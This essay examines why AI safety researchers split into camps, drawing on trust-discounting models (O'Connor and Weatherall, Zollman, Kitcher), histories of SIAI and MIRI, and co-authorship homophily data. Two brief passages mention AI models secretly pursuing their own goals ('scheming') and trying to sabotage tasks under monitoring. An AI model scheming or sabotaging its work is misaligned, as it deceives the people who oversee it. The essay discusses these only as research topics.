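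new credence = w × (credence if she trusted Ian fully) + (1 − w) × (old credence)

The weight w is 1 − m × d, or zero if m × d is more than 1.

Suppose B works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and Ian succeeds with it in seven of ten tries. This result is about five times as likely if B is the better method (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06). Jill starts at 0.30 and would move to 0.68 if she trusted Ian fully. The table shows where she ends up when m is 2.

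| Ian's credence before the test | Distance from Jill | Weight on his result | Jill's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.30 |

Ian's data are the same in every row, but they change Jill's belief a lot when he is nearly undecided and not at all when he is already confident. She therefore ignores the people who have seen the most evidence for B.

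The gap can also grow while both move in the right direction. If Ian starts at 0.60, his own result takes him to 0.88, while Jill only gets to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will trust his next result less. If he has seven successes again, she still just passes 0.50 and begins to test B herself. If she had started at 0.25, the first result would have taken her to 0.36. Ian, at 0.88, would then be more than 0.5 away, and nothing he found could move her while he stayed that confident.

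### When the split is permanent

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 researchers and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Every researcher saw every result, so missing data didn't cause any of the errors. Across all settings, 40 percent of the runs ended in agreement on the better method and 10 percent in agreement on the worse one. The other 50 percent ended in a lasting split, in which some members were almost certain that the better method was better and the rest stayed less than 50 percent confident of it. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings chosen.

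Whatever that choice, a lasting split can happen only if m is greater than 1, because only then can two researchers be far enough apart for one to ignore the other completely. When m is 1.1, a researcher with a credence of 0.04 ignores one with a credence of 0.99. When m is exactly 1, everyone keeps a little influence over everyone else and the community always agrees eventually, though it takes two or three times as long as with full trust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), a later set of simulations, also found that discounting a neighbour's evidence delays agreement on the truth.

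More distrust leads to more splits and a larger share of the community believing in the worse method. Splits are less likely when one method is much better, because strong results raise people's confidence in it before their beliefs diverge, but when trust is low enough, nearly every community splits. In a harsher version, researchers suspect opponents of misleading them and move away from whatever an opponent's data support. Splits are then slightly more common, and the doubters end up almost certain that B is worse.

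Group size matters much less than trust. Larger communities split slightly more often because they are more likely to contain at least one person who never comes to agree with the rest, and O'Connor and Weatherall count a single holdout as a split. A small field is therefore slightly less likely to split, but it can still split, and in a community of two researchers one holdout is half the members.

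Real researchers disagree about several things at once. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to people who hold several beliefs and base their trust on all of them. Jill may then discount Ian's data on one question, even though they agree on it, because they disagree about another. In AI safety, a dispute about whether governments should halt AI development could similarly reduce trust in an unrelated measurement.

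### The case for keeping apart

Trust can also do harm, because results that are misleading by chance spread through a community as easily as good evidence. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used the original model, without any discounting, to compare communities in which everyone sees everyone's results with communities in which people see only a few neighbours' results. The closely connected communities agreed sooner, but the sparsely connected ones were more likely to agree on the better method.

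When every researcher sees all the results, one unlucky series of trials can push everyone's confidence in B below 0.5, and then nobody tests B. If the researchers are arranged in a ring and each hears only from the two beside them, the same bad luck misleads only a few people. The rest keep testing B, and their later results can persuade the others to test it again.

Zollman (2009) used the history of peptic ulcers to show why a community needs some diversity. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers was old, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's landmark paper on it appeared only around 1983, according to a University of Washington lecture, and they won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Zollman thought a community could keep such an idea alive either by limiting communication or by having members with extreme opinions that take a lot of evidence to shift. He warned against doing both,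 because the two together "make the diversity too stable" and leave the community worse off than either would alone (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). A field whose members hold strong views about AI therefore has less need to limit communication.

In a related argument, the philosopher Philip Kitcher held that a scientific community should have people working on both of two rival theories when the evidence is nearly even. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51 to 49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, all of them would change sides that day, and Kitcher thought such a community would be badly run. He also praised the few geologists who went on developing continental drift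 in the 1920s and 1930s, when physics seemed to rule it out.

Kitcher's simplest model has N researchers looking for the structure of a molecule by two methods. In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

chance = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. If only one of the methods can succeed, the best number of people to put on the first is

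n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With invented values of 0.6 and 0.3 for the two methods' prospects and 0.1 for k, the formula puts about 13.5 of 20 researchers on the better method. If all 20 use that method, the community has a 52 percent chance of success. If 13 use it and 7 use the other, the chance rises to 59 percent, even though everyone, including those 7, considers the other method less promising. With only 6 researchers, the formula gives more than 6, so all of them should use the better method. Dividing the work starts to help at about 7 people on these numbers. A field of about six people, as in Bostrom's early guess, therefore had less reason to pursue several approaches than today's field of hundreds.

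The essay *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* objects that truth-seeking chemists who saw the evidence as split 51 to 49 would suspend judgement and look into both theories without special encouragement. This is plausible when the evidence is so even, and it supports Kitcher's view that both theories deserve work. The objection is weaker for continental drift, where the evidence seemed one-sided. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that small changes to two of the model's main assumptions make it behave quite differently. The example above shows that dividing the work can be worthwhile, but a real field can't use the formula to decide how many people to assign to each approach.

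### Limits of Zollman's result

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They found that sparse communication improves accuracy only on hard questions, where the community is small, each researcher collects little data at a time, and the two methods are nearly equal. Zollman had set B's success rate at 50.1 percent. In communities of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when that rate was 51 percent and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

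Size also made a large difference. With 100 researchers and B at 50.1 percent, the ring always found the better method, and the fully connected community found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, almost a hundred times as long as the connected community, which took 20. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have little time for that kind of delay.

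Rosenstock and colleagues thought it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They suggested that a community could require more evidence before dropping a method, or have some members keep testing whichever method looks worse. Both measures prevent a hasty decision while letting everyone use all the results. In a preprint of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) had called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but in the published version they said only that their results should lower confidence in the effect.

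Experiments with people give Zollman some support, but the evidence is mixed. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of work on group problem-solving, reports that closely connected groups do best on easy problems, where a good solution spreads fast, and that groups with fewer connections do better on harder ones because they keep considering more ideas. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a contrary finding, in which efficient communication was still better on balance because enough diversity survived.

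### Evidence from divided fields

O'Connor and Weatherall's main real-world example is Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. Doctors have argued since the early 1990s about whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Most physicians think long courses don't help, and cite randomised trials that found no benefit. A minority treat patients for "chronic Lyme" and cite animal studies in which the bacterium survived treatment. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same papers, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

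The model would produce this pattern, but other causes can too. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a related model in which researchers like to act as their neighbours do, which can also lead to a lasting split. Such a model shows only how a split could arise, and many of its results change with the settings. The cause matters in practice because a remedy for distrust may leave conformity unchanged.

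In April 2025, Sulik, Rim and colleagues reported evidence of another cause in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*. They asked 7,973 researchers in psychology and related fields for their positions on 16 disputed questions, such as whether the mind is like a computer and whether personality is stable over a lifetime, and gave them questionnaires about how they think. Researchers comfortable with ambiguity were less inclined to believe that people act from rational self-interest, or that things like working memory really exist.

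These links were weak, with statistically significant correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. But even after Sulik and colleagues controlled for research areas, topics and methods, researchers who thought alike tended to hold similar positions. Some divisions may therefore partly reflect what sort of explanation a person finds satisfying. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, researchers differ only in their starting credences, and full trust would always lead them to agree. If Sulik and colleagues are right, trust may not be enough to bring real researchers to agreement.

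They also compared the answers with publication records. Working in the same area or with the same methods predicted having similar co-authors far better than agreeing on the disputed questions did. The effect of shared opinions was about an eighth that of a shared research area. Psychologists seem to choose co-authors mainly by the kind of work they do, so two who never write together do not necessarily distrust each other.

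The survey doesn't test the discounting formula, because nobody measured how much weight the psychologists gave to an opponent's data. Only 3 percent of those invited took part, and they had published more than those who didn't. A direct test would show researchers the same result attributed to different people and measure how much each version changed their views.

### What AI safety lacks

The simulated researchers have the great advantage of repeated, comparable results. Every trial of method B has the same chance of success, so ten trials by Ian and ten by Jill can be combined into twenty. Yudkowsky objected to testing in 2013 because he thought a superintelligence's first action in the real world would be drawn from a different distribution. If he was right, results from weaker systems can't be combined in this way, however much people trust those who report them.

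The general approaches in AI safety also produce different kinds of result. Jill at least knows what seven successes would mean if Ian is honest, but a proof about an ideal agent can't be counted as a success or a failure on the same scale as an experiment on a language model. Steinhardt could accept that a MIRI theorem was correct and still think he had learned nothing from it about how to make a real system safe. Distrust of data would explain little of that disagreement.

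Kitcher's model has a similar limitation. It assumes that anyone can recognise the right answer once it is found, so that people who backed the losing method can abandon it and adopt that answer. But the AI safety field has no agreed way to check whether a team has solved alignment.

The discounting model fits narrower questions better. Researchers can run hundreds of trials to measure how often a monitoring system catches an AI model trying to sabotage its task, and a sceptic with access to the same model can repeat the test. The fit is still imperfect, because everyone in the simulations wants the same thing, whereas a company that tests its own model also profits from selling it.

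### Declining to co-author and declining to believe

In these models, distrust of other researchers' evidence harms the community, but working separately does not. Kitcher's researchers work on different methods and never need to write a paper together, and the community gains from this because everyone accepts the answer once somebody finds it. In Zollman's ring, most people never hear from each other directly, but good results still reach them through their neighbours. O'Connor and Weatherall's researchers can all see the same data, but some stay wrong permanently because they don't believe what the other side has found.

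A larger research community has more reason to divide its work, because in Kitcher's model it has more people to spare for the less promising method. It also has less reason to keep results apart, since Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit of sparse communication shrinks as a community grows. An outside researcher who turns down a joint paper with MIRI or Anthropic to pursue another approach may well help the field, but is more likely to do harm by dismissing their experimental results because of that disagreement.

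Refusing to work together can still cause harm indirectly, because joint work is one way to learn whether somebody's data are sound. In the model, researchers always trust their own results. If Jill were stuck at 0.36 and ran ten trials of B herself, seven successes would take her to 0.74. But she never runs those trials, because below 0.5 she uses only method A. Opponents can get past this obstacle by running a test together, as the consciousness researchers did.

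For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that a neutral group should review all the evidence, hoping that each side will trust people whose views are closer to its own than its opponents' are. Jill also learned most from a colleague who was almost undecided, as the table shows. An organisation that wants to convince its critics may therefore do better to have a moderate repeat its experiment than to send its most committed researcher to explain it. Critics can also choose to be less suspicious than Jill. Dewey, for example, would have given a lower estimate if MIRI had not been confident in its own work.

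Some distrust is healthy. In 1954 the heads of the big tobacco firms set up a committee that claimed to study the health effects of smoking and selectively shared misleading results. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one researcher is biased in this way, and the others do much better if they learn to give that person's data less weight. They suggest distrusting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, which protects against bias without penalising anyone for their opinions. In AI safety that advice works only where several groups have measured the same thing. Where they haven't, outside researchers can ask whether they would doubt the same data from somebody who shared their approach. A company's financial interest in a safety test, for example, would be a reason for caution even if the company and the researcher agreed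 about everything else.

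## Membership, reputation and secrecy

Outside researchers have to see an organisation's results before they can decide whether to trust them. In a small field, much of the useful information passes between people who know each other, through drafts, private conversations and unpublished work. Researchers outside those circles may be unable to work with an organisation even if they agree with its approach. Many critics are also outside those circles, so people can easily mistake the effects of membership, reputation or secrecy for the effects of disagreement.

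### Invisible colleges and boundary work

In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane studied two research specialities, one in mathematics and one in rural sociology. In each she found a small group of productive researchers who traded drafts and news informally and kept the rest of the speciality connected. Members of such a group hear about results long before journals publish them, and they also hear about failed attempts, which journals seldom publish.

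SIAI relied on a circle of this kind. In 2011 Wei Dai asked it to publish the reasoning behind its strategic decisions so outsiders could look for errors. Luke Muehlhauser answered that the arguments were scattered across dozens of conversations. He expected to learn more from an hour with Paul Christiano and an hour with Nick Bostrom than from four hours of writing up his thinking for strangers. He also feared that he would sound crazy to readers without the background. Dai replied that open online discussion of decision theory had produced progress and a pool of interested people, some of whom became SIAI research associates.

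Neither Christiano nor Bostrom was on SIAI's staff, and Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points. Muehlhauser valued them because they already knew the subject well. A stranger with the same objections as Christiano would have had much more trouble getting an hour of SIAI's time.

The field now has several such circles. *aog's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous forum writer, describes two influential "scenes". One includes MIRI, Less Wrong and the campaign group Pause AI, and its members think catastrophe is likely and want to pause or stop AI development. The other includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and works on practical safety techniques. aog thinks such scenes make new ideas more likely, because members share assumptions and can make sense of thoughts that would puzzle outsiders. But when a circle forms around a strategy, people who reject that strategy may also miss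 the news its members share.

Members of the AI safety community sometimes argue that a person's strategy affects whether it is safe to talk to them at all. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. One critic in the community argued that people can share information freely with forecasting groups only if the recipients don't use it to profit from speeding up AI.

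The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983 for the way scientists distinguish science from other activities to gain authority, money or independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who stressed that science was practical when he compared it with religion and theoretical when he compared it with engineering.

People draw similar boundaries around AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project meant to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. Research on racial bias in hiring software would qualify. They argue that many AI safety researchers and organisations talk as though the field were about catastrophes caused by future systems. Under that narrower definition, a researcher who studies bias may miss out on the field's workshops and grants even if nobody finds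 fault with the research.

### What academics saw in SIAI

Academics treated SIAI as an outsider. In 2011 an online critic told the institute that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky thought most of the work on Friendly AI was understanding general AI rigorously. The critic argued that ordinary AI researchers should therefore be able to recognise any progress SIAI had made, and said that they didn't. Most of SIAI's publications were high-level arguments.

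Carl Shulman answered that the philosopher David Chalmers had called SIAI's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that SIAI hadn't done more to explain it to academics. Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had also found SIAI's work helpful. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that nobody on SIAI's staff had a doctorate. He said Yudkowsky had spent several years blogging and writing a book, partly to recruit researchers, and was reluctant to release work that might help others build general AI.

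The critic's argument had a gap, because academics can't recognise progress that an institute keeps to itself, but SIAI couldn't expect credit for that progress either. The low status of alignment research also mattered. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". The computer scientist Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to convert them to a religion.

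Academics who dismissed SIAI without reading its work were judging its reputation. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was a fairer test of the research because its reviewers read the papers, and most reviewers were still unimpressed. Better manners or more doctorates would have led more people to read SIAI's work in 2011, but perhaps not many more to think well of it.

### A study of the AI safety community

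In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, began funding AI safety through the FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, had known the field as a tight-knit community on the edge of academia. She and four colleagues at Princeton University set out to learn what would happen when it received so much money.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that these activities support each other. A computer science student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, choose a career based on what people there say, join a technology company, and keep reading the forums'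 research in the evenings. Prizes and career programmes also spread the community's ideas, and its members carry those ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

In Overthink's podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that people post research on the forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because they think the matter is urgent. Much of this work, she said, is unpaid. Most of the people her team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or statistics, and some came from philosophy and physics. They had read the same few books. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for a code of research conduct, summarises the study's main concerns as heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike.

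Ahmed also met people who worked with the community without sharing its views. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she recalled people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Some computer science professors took a term off teaching with FTX money, which they thought of as an ordinary grant. Belonging or funding mattered more to these people than agreement, and some of them may never have considered whether they disagreed.

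Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms that AI already causes. Crane found close informal networks among mathematicians too, so a description of one community can't show that it is unusually closed. Starting from the FTX fund may also have made effective altruism look more central than starting from the companies' safety teams would have. A Less Wrong reader had trouble finding the main takeaway in the introduction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* says that the study sets no standards for good research, and proposes that researchers share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check them.

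A similar objection applies to how the paper itself was published. It appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, and Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that she had looked for papers on power in AI that hadn't found a publisher elsewhere. The contributors then reviewed each other's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative about the community or too general, and he thought computing researchers discouraged criticism of themselves. He may be right, but a circle of sympathetic reviewers is also an invisible college. AI safety researchers, who are the most likely to find mistakes in the paper's observations, probably had little part in the review, though that doesn't make the observations false.

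### Ben Goertzel's roles at SIAI

Before his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Ben Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at SIAI. In 2008 SIAI and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence. Goertzel held the title while SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog, but he never directed any of SIAI's other research. The relationship weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as SIAI's leader. SIAI decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title.

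He was still an adviser in October 2010, when he published an attack on what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea". In the copy on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he defines this as the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He could find no clear argument for it anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

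1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI started from a provably friendly design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

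Goertzel found the first premise fairly plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were robust, having changed many times already, and that AI would approach the dangerous level gradually. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe. He wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers or robot helpers, and study how they behaved. People could then develop a theory of AI ethics from the results and decide whether to go further.

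Someone who accepts the Scary Idea shouldn't build a system like OpenCog or publish instructions for one, and Goertzel said this was why SIAI's researchers did no practical work on general AI. Disagreement about approach is therefore the most likely reason the joint project ended, although he mentions only the new leader and the change of focus. SIAI had funded him under its previous leader, so the disagreement alone did not rule out the project.

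The disagreement blocked no other cooperation. Goertzel spoke at SIAI's Singularity Summits and praised the institute for inviting speakers who strongly disagreed with it. He also chaired Humanity+, a futurist organisation, and served on its board with Vassar. He had a company, a reputation and friends at SIAI, so his standing was never in doubt. Some of SIAI's supporters, however, told him they hoped his work would fail so that he didn't kill everybody.

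### Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk"

Carla Zoe Cremer of the University of Oxford and Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge had a worse experience as critics. In "Democratising Risk", published in December 2021, they argued that research on threats to humanity's survival depended on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, and that many more people should have a say in how to handle such threats.

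In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over writing their paper. The quarrels were about whether they should publish it, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the scholars they criticised would be upset. Some senior scholars had told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could end their chances of funding from organisations such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified, but thought it was bad for the field either way.

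Some readers thanked the writers for speaking up, while others thought reviewers might have disliked the paper because it was weak. It is hard to tell whether reviewers objected to the paper's quality or to its criticism of the movement, because people who identify with a movement are likely to find criticism of it less convincing.

Anyone can confirm that the paper appeared and that both authors kept working. Kemp led a widely read 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change. The private warnings are much harder to check, since the authors didn't name the people who gave them. They also reported a fear of losing money but didn't identify a refused grant. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement, which suggests that they welcomed some criticism, at least when insiders had asked for it and would judge it.

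According to the authors, concern about reputation was the main obstacle to cooperation. Their collaborators apparently worried about what would happen once the criticism was public, though expressing the same views over lunch might not have harmed them. Concentrated funding makes such worries reasonable even if no funder ever punishes a critic. Nobody can know how many scholars had similar objections and decided not to write them down.

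### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that new results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. His main reasons were that research that made intelligence less confusing might also help people build more powerful AI, and that MIRI's researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share. They would also save the time it takes to explain unfinished work to others.

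A year later Buck Shlegeris of MIRI took questions from the public in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He said his private technical work involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs, and that there were many questions about it he couldn't answer. He spent roughly half his time on outreach and recruitment, which included handling admissions for AI risk workshops for computer scientists, interviewing engineers, and managing grants that let people study machine learning for three months.

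Outsiders could therefore still join MIRI, but they could not examine most of its research until they had joined. Before then, they could judge the people they met at a workshop and the papers from earlier years. This favours applicants who already trust an organisation and gives sceptics no new evidence that might persuade them. Shlegeris asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the experts will think their research direction is misguided.

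Secrecy also made MIRI's disagreements look bigger than they were. In a later online discussion, one alignment researcher said he knew almost nothing about the private research except that it involved Haskell programmers. Another had concluded that MIRI despised experiments and thought most people in the field were only pretending to care about alignment. He changed his mind after a MIRI staff member explained that the institute found some of this work interesting but didn't think it brought a solution much closer. The staff member agreed that it was mostly MIRI's job to make its views clear.

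The conversation cleared up an insulting misunderstanding, but a real disagreement remained about how much experiments on current models can reveal about more capable AI. That disagreement was precise enough to test. Another participant predicted that MIRI would find the result of almost any experiment less informative than he did, and he offered to bet on it.

By the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that its main private research wasn't working. Outsiders couldn't judge that research because it was secret. A mathematician who shared all of MIRI's views would have seen no more of it than Goertzel did, unless MIRI hired them. But the secrecy came from MIRI's strategy, as did SIAI's earlier reluctance to publish.

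MIRI's side of the argument is sometimes missing for simpler reasons. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in the field about their views in 2023 and 2024, and many criticised MIRI. The interviewer had approached several members of MIRI's team, but none was available.

### How newcomers and critics enter the field now

A newcomer today has more ways into the field than Dai or Goertzel had, but also far more competition. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Many of the people it rejects presumably agree with the field's aims and remain outside because there aren't enough places.

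Personal contacts still help. Alex Altair, who recently chose researchers for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that taking on someone he knows is much easier, because he has to vet a stranger from the internet. The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of Less Wrong, admits only writers who have won significant trust from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on Less Wrong. Its moderators say doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. An established professor may not want to spend months earning a reputation on a website, particularly one that some academics look down on.

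Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. None of these reasons is a disagreement about how to make AI safe, but they keep academics from seeing the work. Language processing researchers complain that, as a result, newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep reinventing existing methods.

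Outside critics can get a hearing. In 2025 a team of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the overconfident ape language research of fifty years ago. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers, and asked for more careful methods. They took the risk seriously, which probably made their criticism easier to accept than Cremer and Kemp's attack on the field's whole outlook. Transformer is another example. It has described the influence that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has on the field.

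In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research that collects data from people, such as experiments on how chatbots affect their users. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines significantly less than researchers on governance or on AI's social effects did. The whole group also rated, from 0 to 4, what kept them from doing research that collects data from people. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of collaborators 1.7, and doubt about whether the methods suited their work 1.3.

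Bo and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to working across disciplines is access to people and knowledge, not disagreement about what matters. But their results also show disagreement about method, with technical researchers seeing less advantage in studying people than social researchers did. One interviewee suspected that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against universities, and another said the safety groups had the "money and presence" at a conference meant for everyone. Most respondents were academics, and the team recruited mainly through that conference, so the people least interested in working across disciplines are probably missing.

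At the AI companies, secrecy may now matter more than membership. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about how a paper would look. Researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. Another former employee said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. MIRI, by contrast, announced that it was withholding its results. An outside researcher who reads a company's safety papers can't tell which studies are missing, even if they agree with the company's approach.

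## What co-authorship data show

Goertzel, Cremer and Kemp all lost joint projects or collaborators, but accounts like theirs can't show how common such losses are. Publication records cover thousands of researchers and show who has written with whom, but not what they believe. Two recent studies used such records to map research on AI risk, and a third examined what the papers discuss.

Two of the three studies are about how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the field concerned with bias, unfairness and other harms AI already causes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two long-running complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Critics on the technical side reply that demands for justice are often too vague for an engineer to build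 into a model.

### Homophily and null models

Homophily is the share of co-authorship ties that join two people in the same group. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo work on safety, and Dan, Eva and Finn work on ethics. Each trio has written a paper together, and Cleo and Dan have also written one together. This gives three ties within safety, three within ethics and one between them, so homophily is 6 out of 7, or 86 percent.

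The figure means little without a comparison to chance. If five of the six people worked on safety, 10 of the 15 possible pairs would contain two safety researchers. Homophily would then average 67 percent even if people chose their partners at random.

A null model supplies the comparison by randomising part of the network. One kind keeps the seven ties and deals out the labels again. There are 20 ways to give three of the six people the safety label:

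| Ties joining people with the same label | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 10 |
| 3 of 7 | 8 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 |

The average is 2.8 out of 7, or 40 percent, far below the real network's 86 percent. But 2 of the 20 ways do as well as the real network, so luck alone would produce this result one time in ten. Ruling out luck takes a network of more than six people, and several thousand is easily enough.

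The other kind of null model keeps each person's number of co-authors but changes who those co-authors are. For example, Ada–Ben and Eva–Finn might become Ada–Eva and Ben–Finn, which would lower homophily to 4 out of 7, or 57 percent.

Researchers can also use null models to test whether a divide makes some people important as go-betweens. In the example, eight of the nine safety–ethics pairs can reach each other only through Cleo or Dan, and the ninth pair is Cleo and Dan themselves. Shuffling the labels reduces the count from eight to an average of 4.8, so much of Cleo and Dan's importance comes from the divide. If shuffling had made no difference, their importance would have come from being well connected.

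### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

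Papers that matched only safety terms are labelled pure safety (2,874 papers), those that matched only ethics terms are labelled pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 are labelled mixed. Each author's label is based on the matches from all of their papers. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

Homophily in this network was 83.1 percent, significantly more than in either null model. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties, it rose to 90.7 percent. They also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps:

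| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the labels were shuffled, chains of up to five steps would be expected to connect 21.5 percent of the safety–ethics pairs, so the real figure is about a fifth lower. The table also shows that at five steps, an ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from safety than from within ethics. Much of the difference between the columns arises because safety researchers are closely connected to each other. At seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average within-group pair was no longer statistically significant.

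The shortfall may also be smaller than it looks. Shuffling two labels amounts to drawing pairs from the whole pool of authors, so it should give roughly the average of the three five-step figures, weighted by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors. That average is about 18.6 percent, not 21.5. The higher figure could have come from including mixed authors, who tend to have published more and so have more connections.

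### Authors who work on both

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51 percent) were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their definitions make this unlikely.

A paper's terms count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so a researcher with only safety matches cannot have co-written a paper in this collection with one who has only ethics matches. If every author had matched only one set of terms, homophily would have been 100 percent. Ties across the divide must involve authors who matched both sets, so Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of these mixed authors to one side. The separate figures for safety (73.5 percent) and ethics (68.2 percent) also fit the total of 83.1 percent only if every author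 is on one of two sides. Many of the "safety" and "ethics" researchers in the headline figure had therefore published papers that matched both sets of terms.

Labelling authors by the field of their joint papers also inflates measured homophily, the tendency to co-author within one's own field. In one example, everyone writes two papers with different partners, a coin toss decides each paper's field, and another toss assigns a label to anyone with one paper in each field. Each co-author on a given safety paper then has a 75 percent chance of being labelled a safety researcher. Two co-authors get the same label 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though no one chose partners by field. Shuffling the labels would give about 50 percent, so the difference would look like a preference for co-authors from the same field.

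The real figure is well above 62.5 percent, so some preference for one's own field probably remains. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels and recompute each author's label from them.

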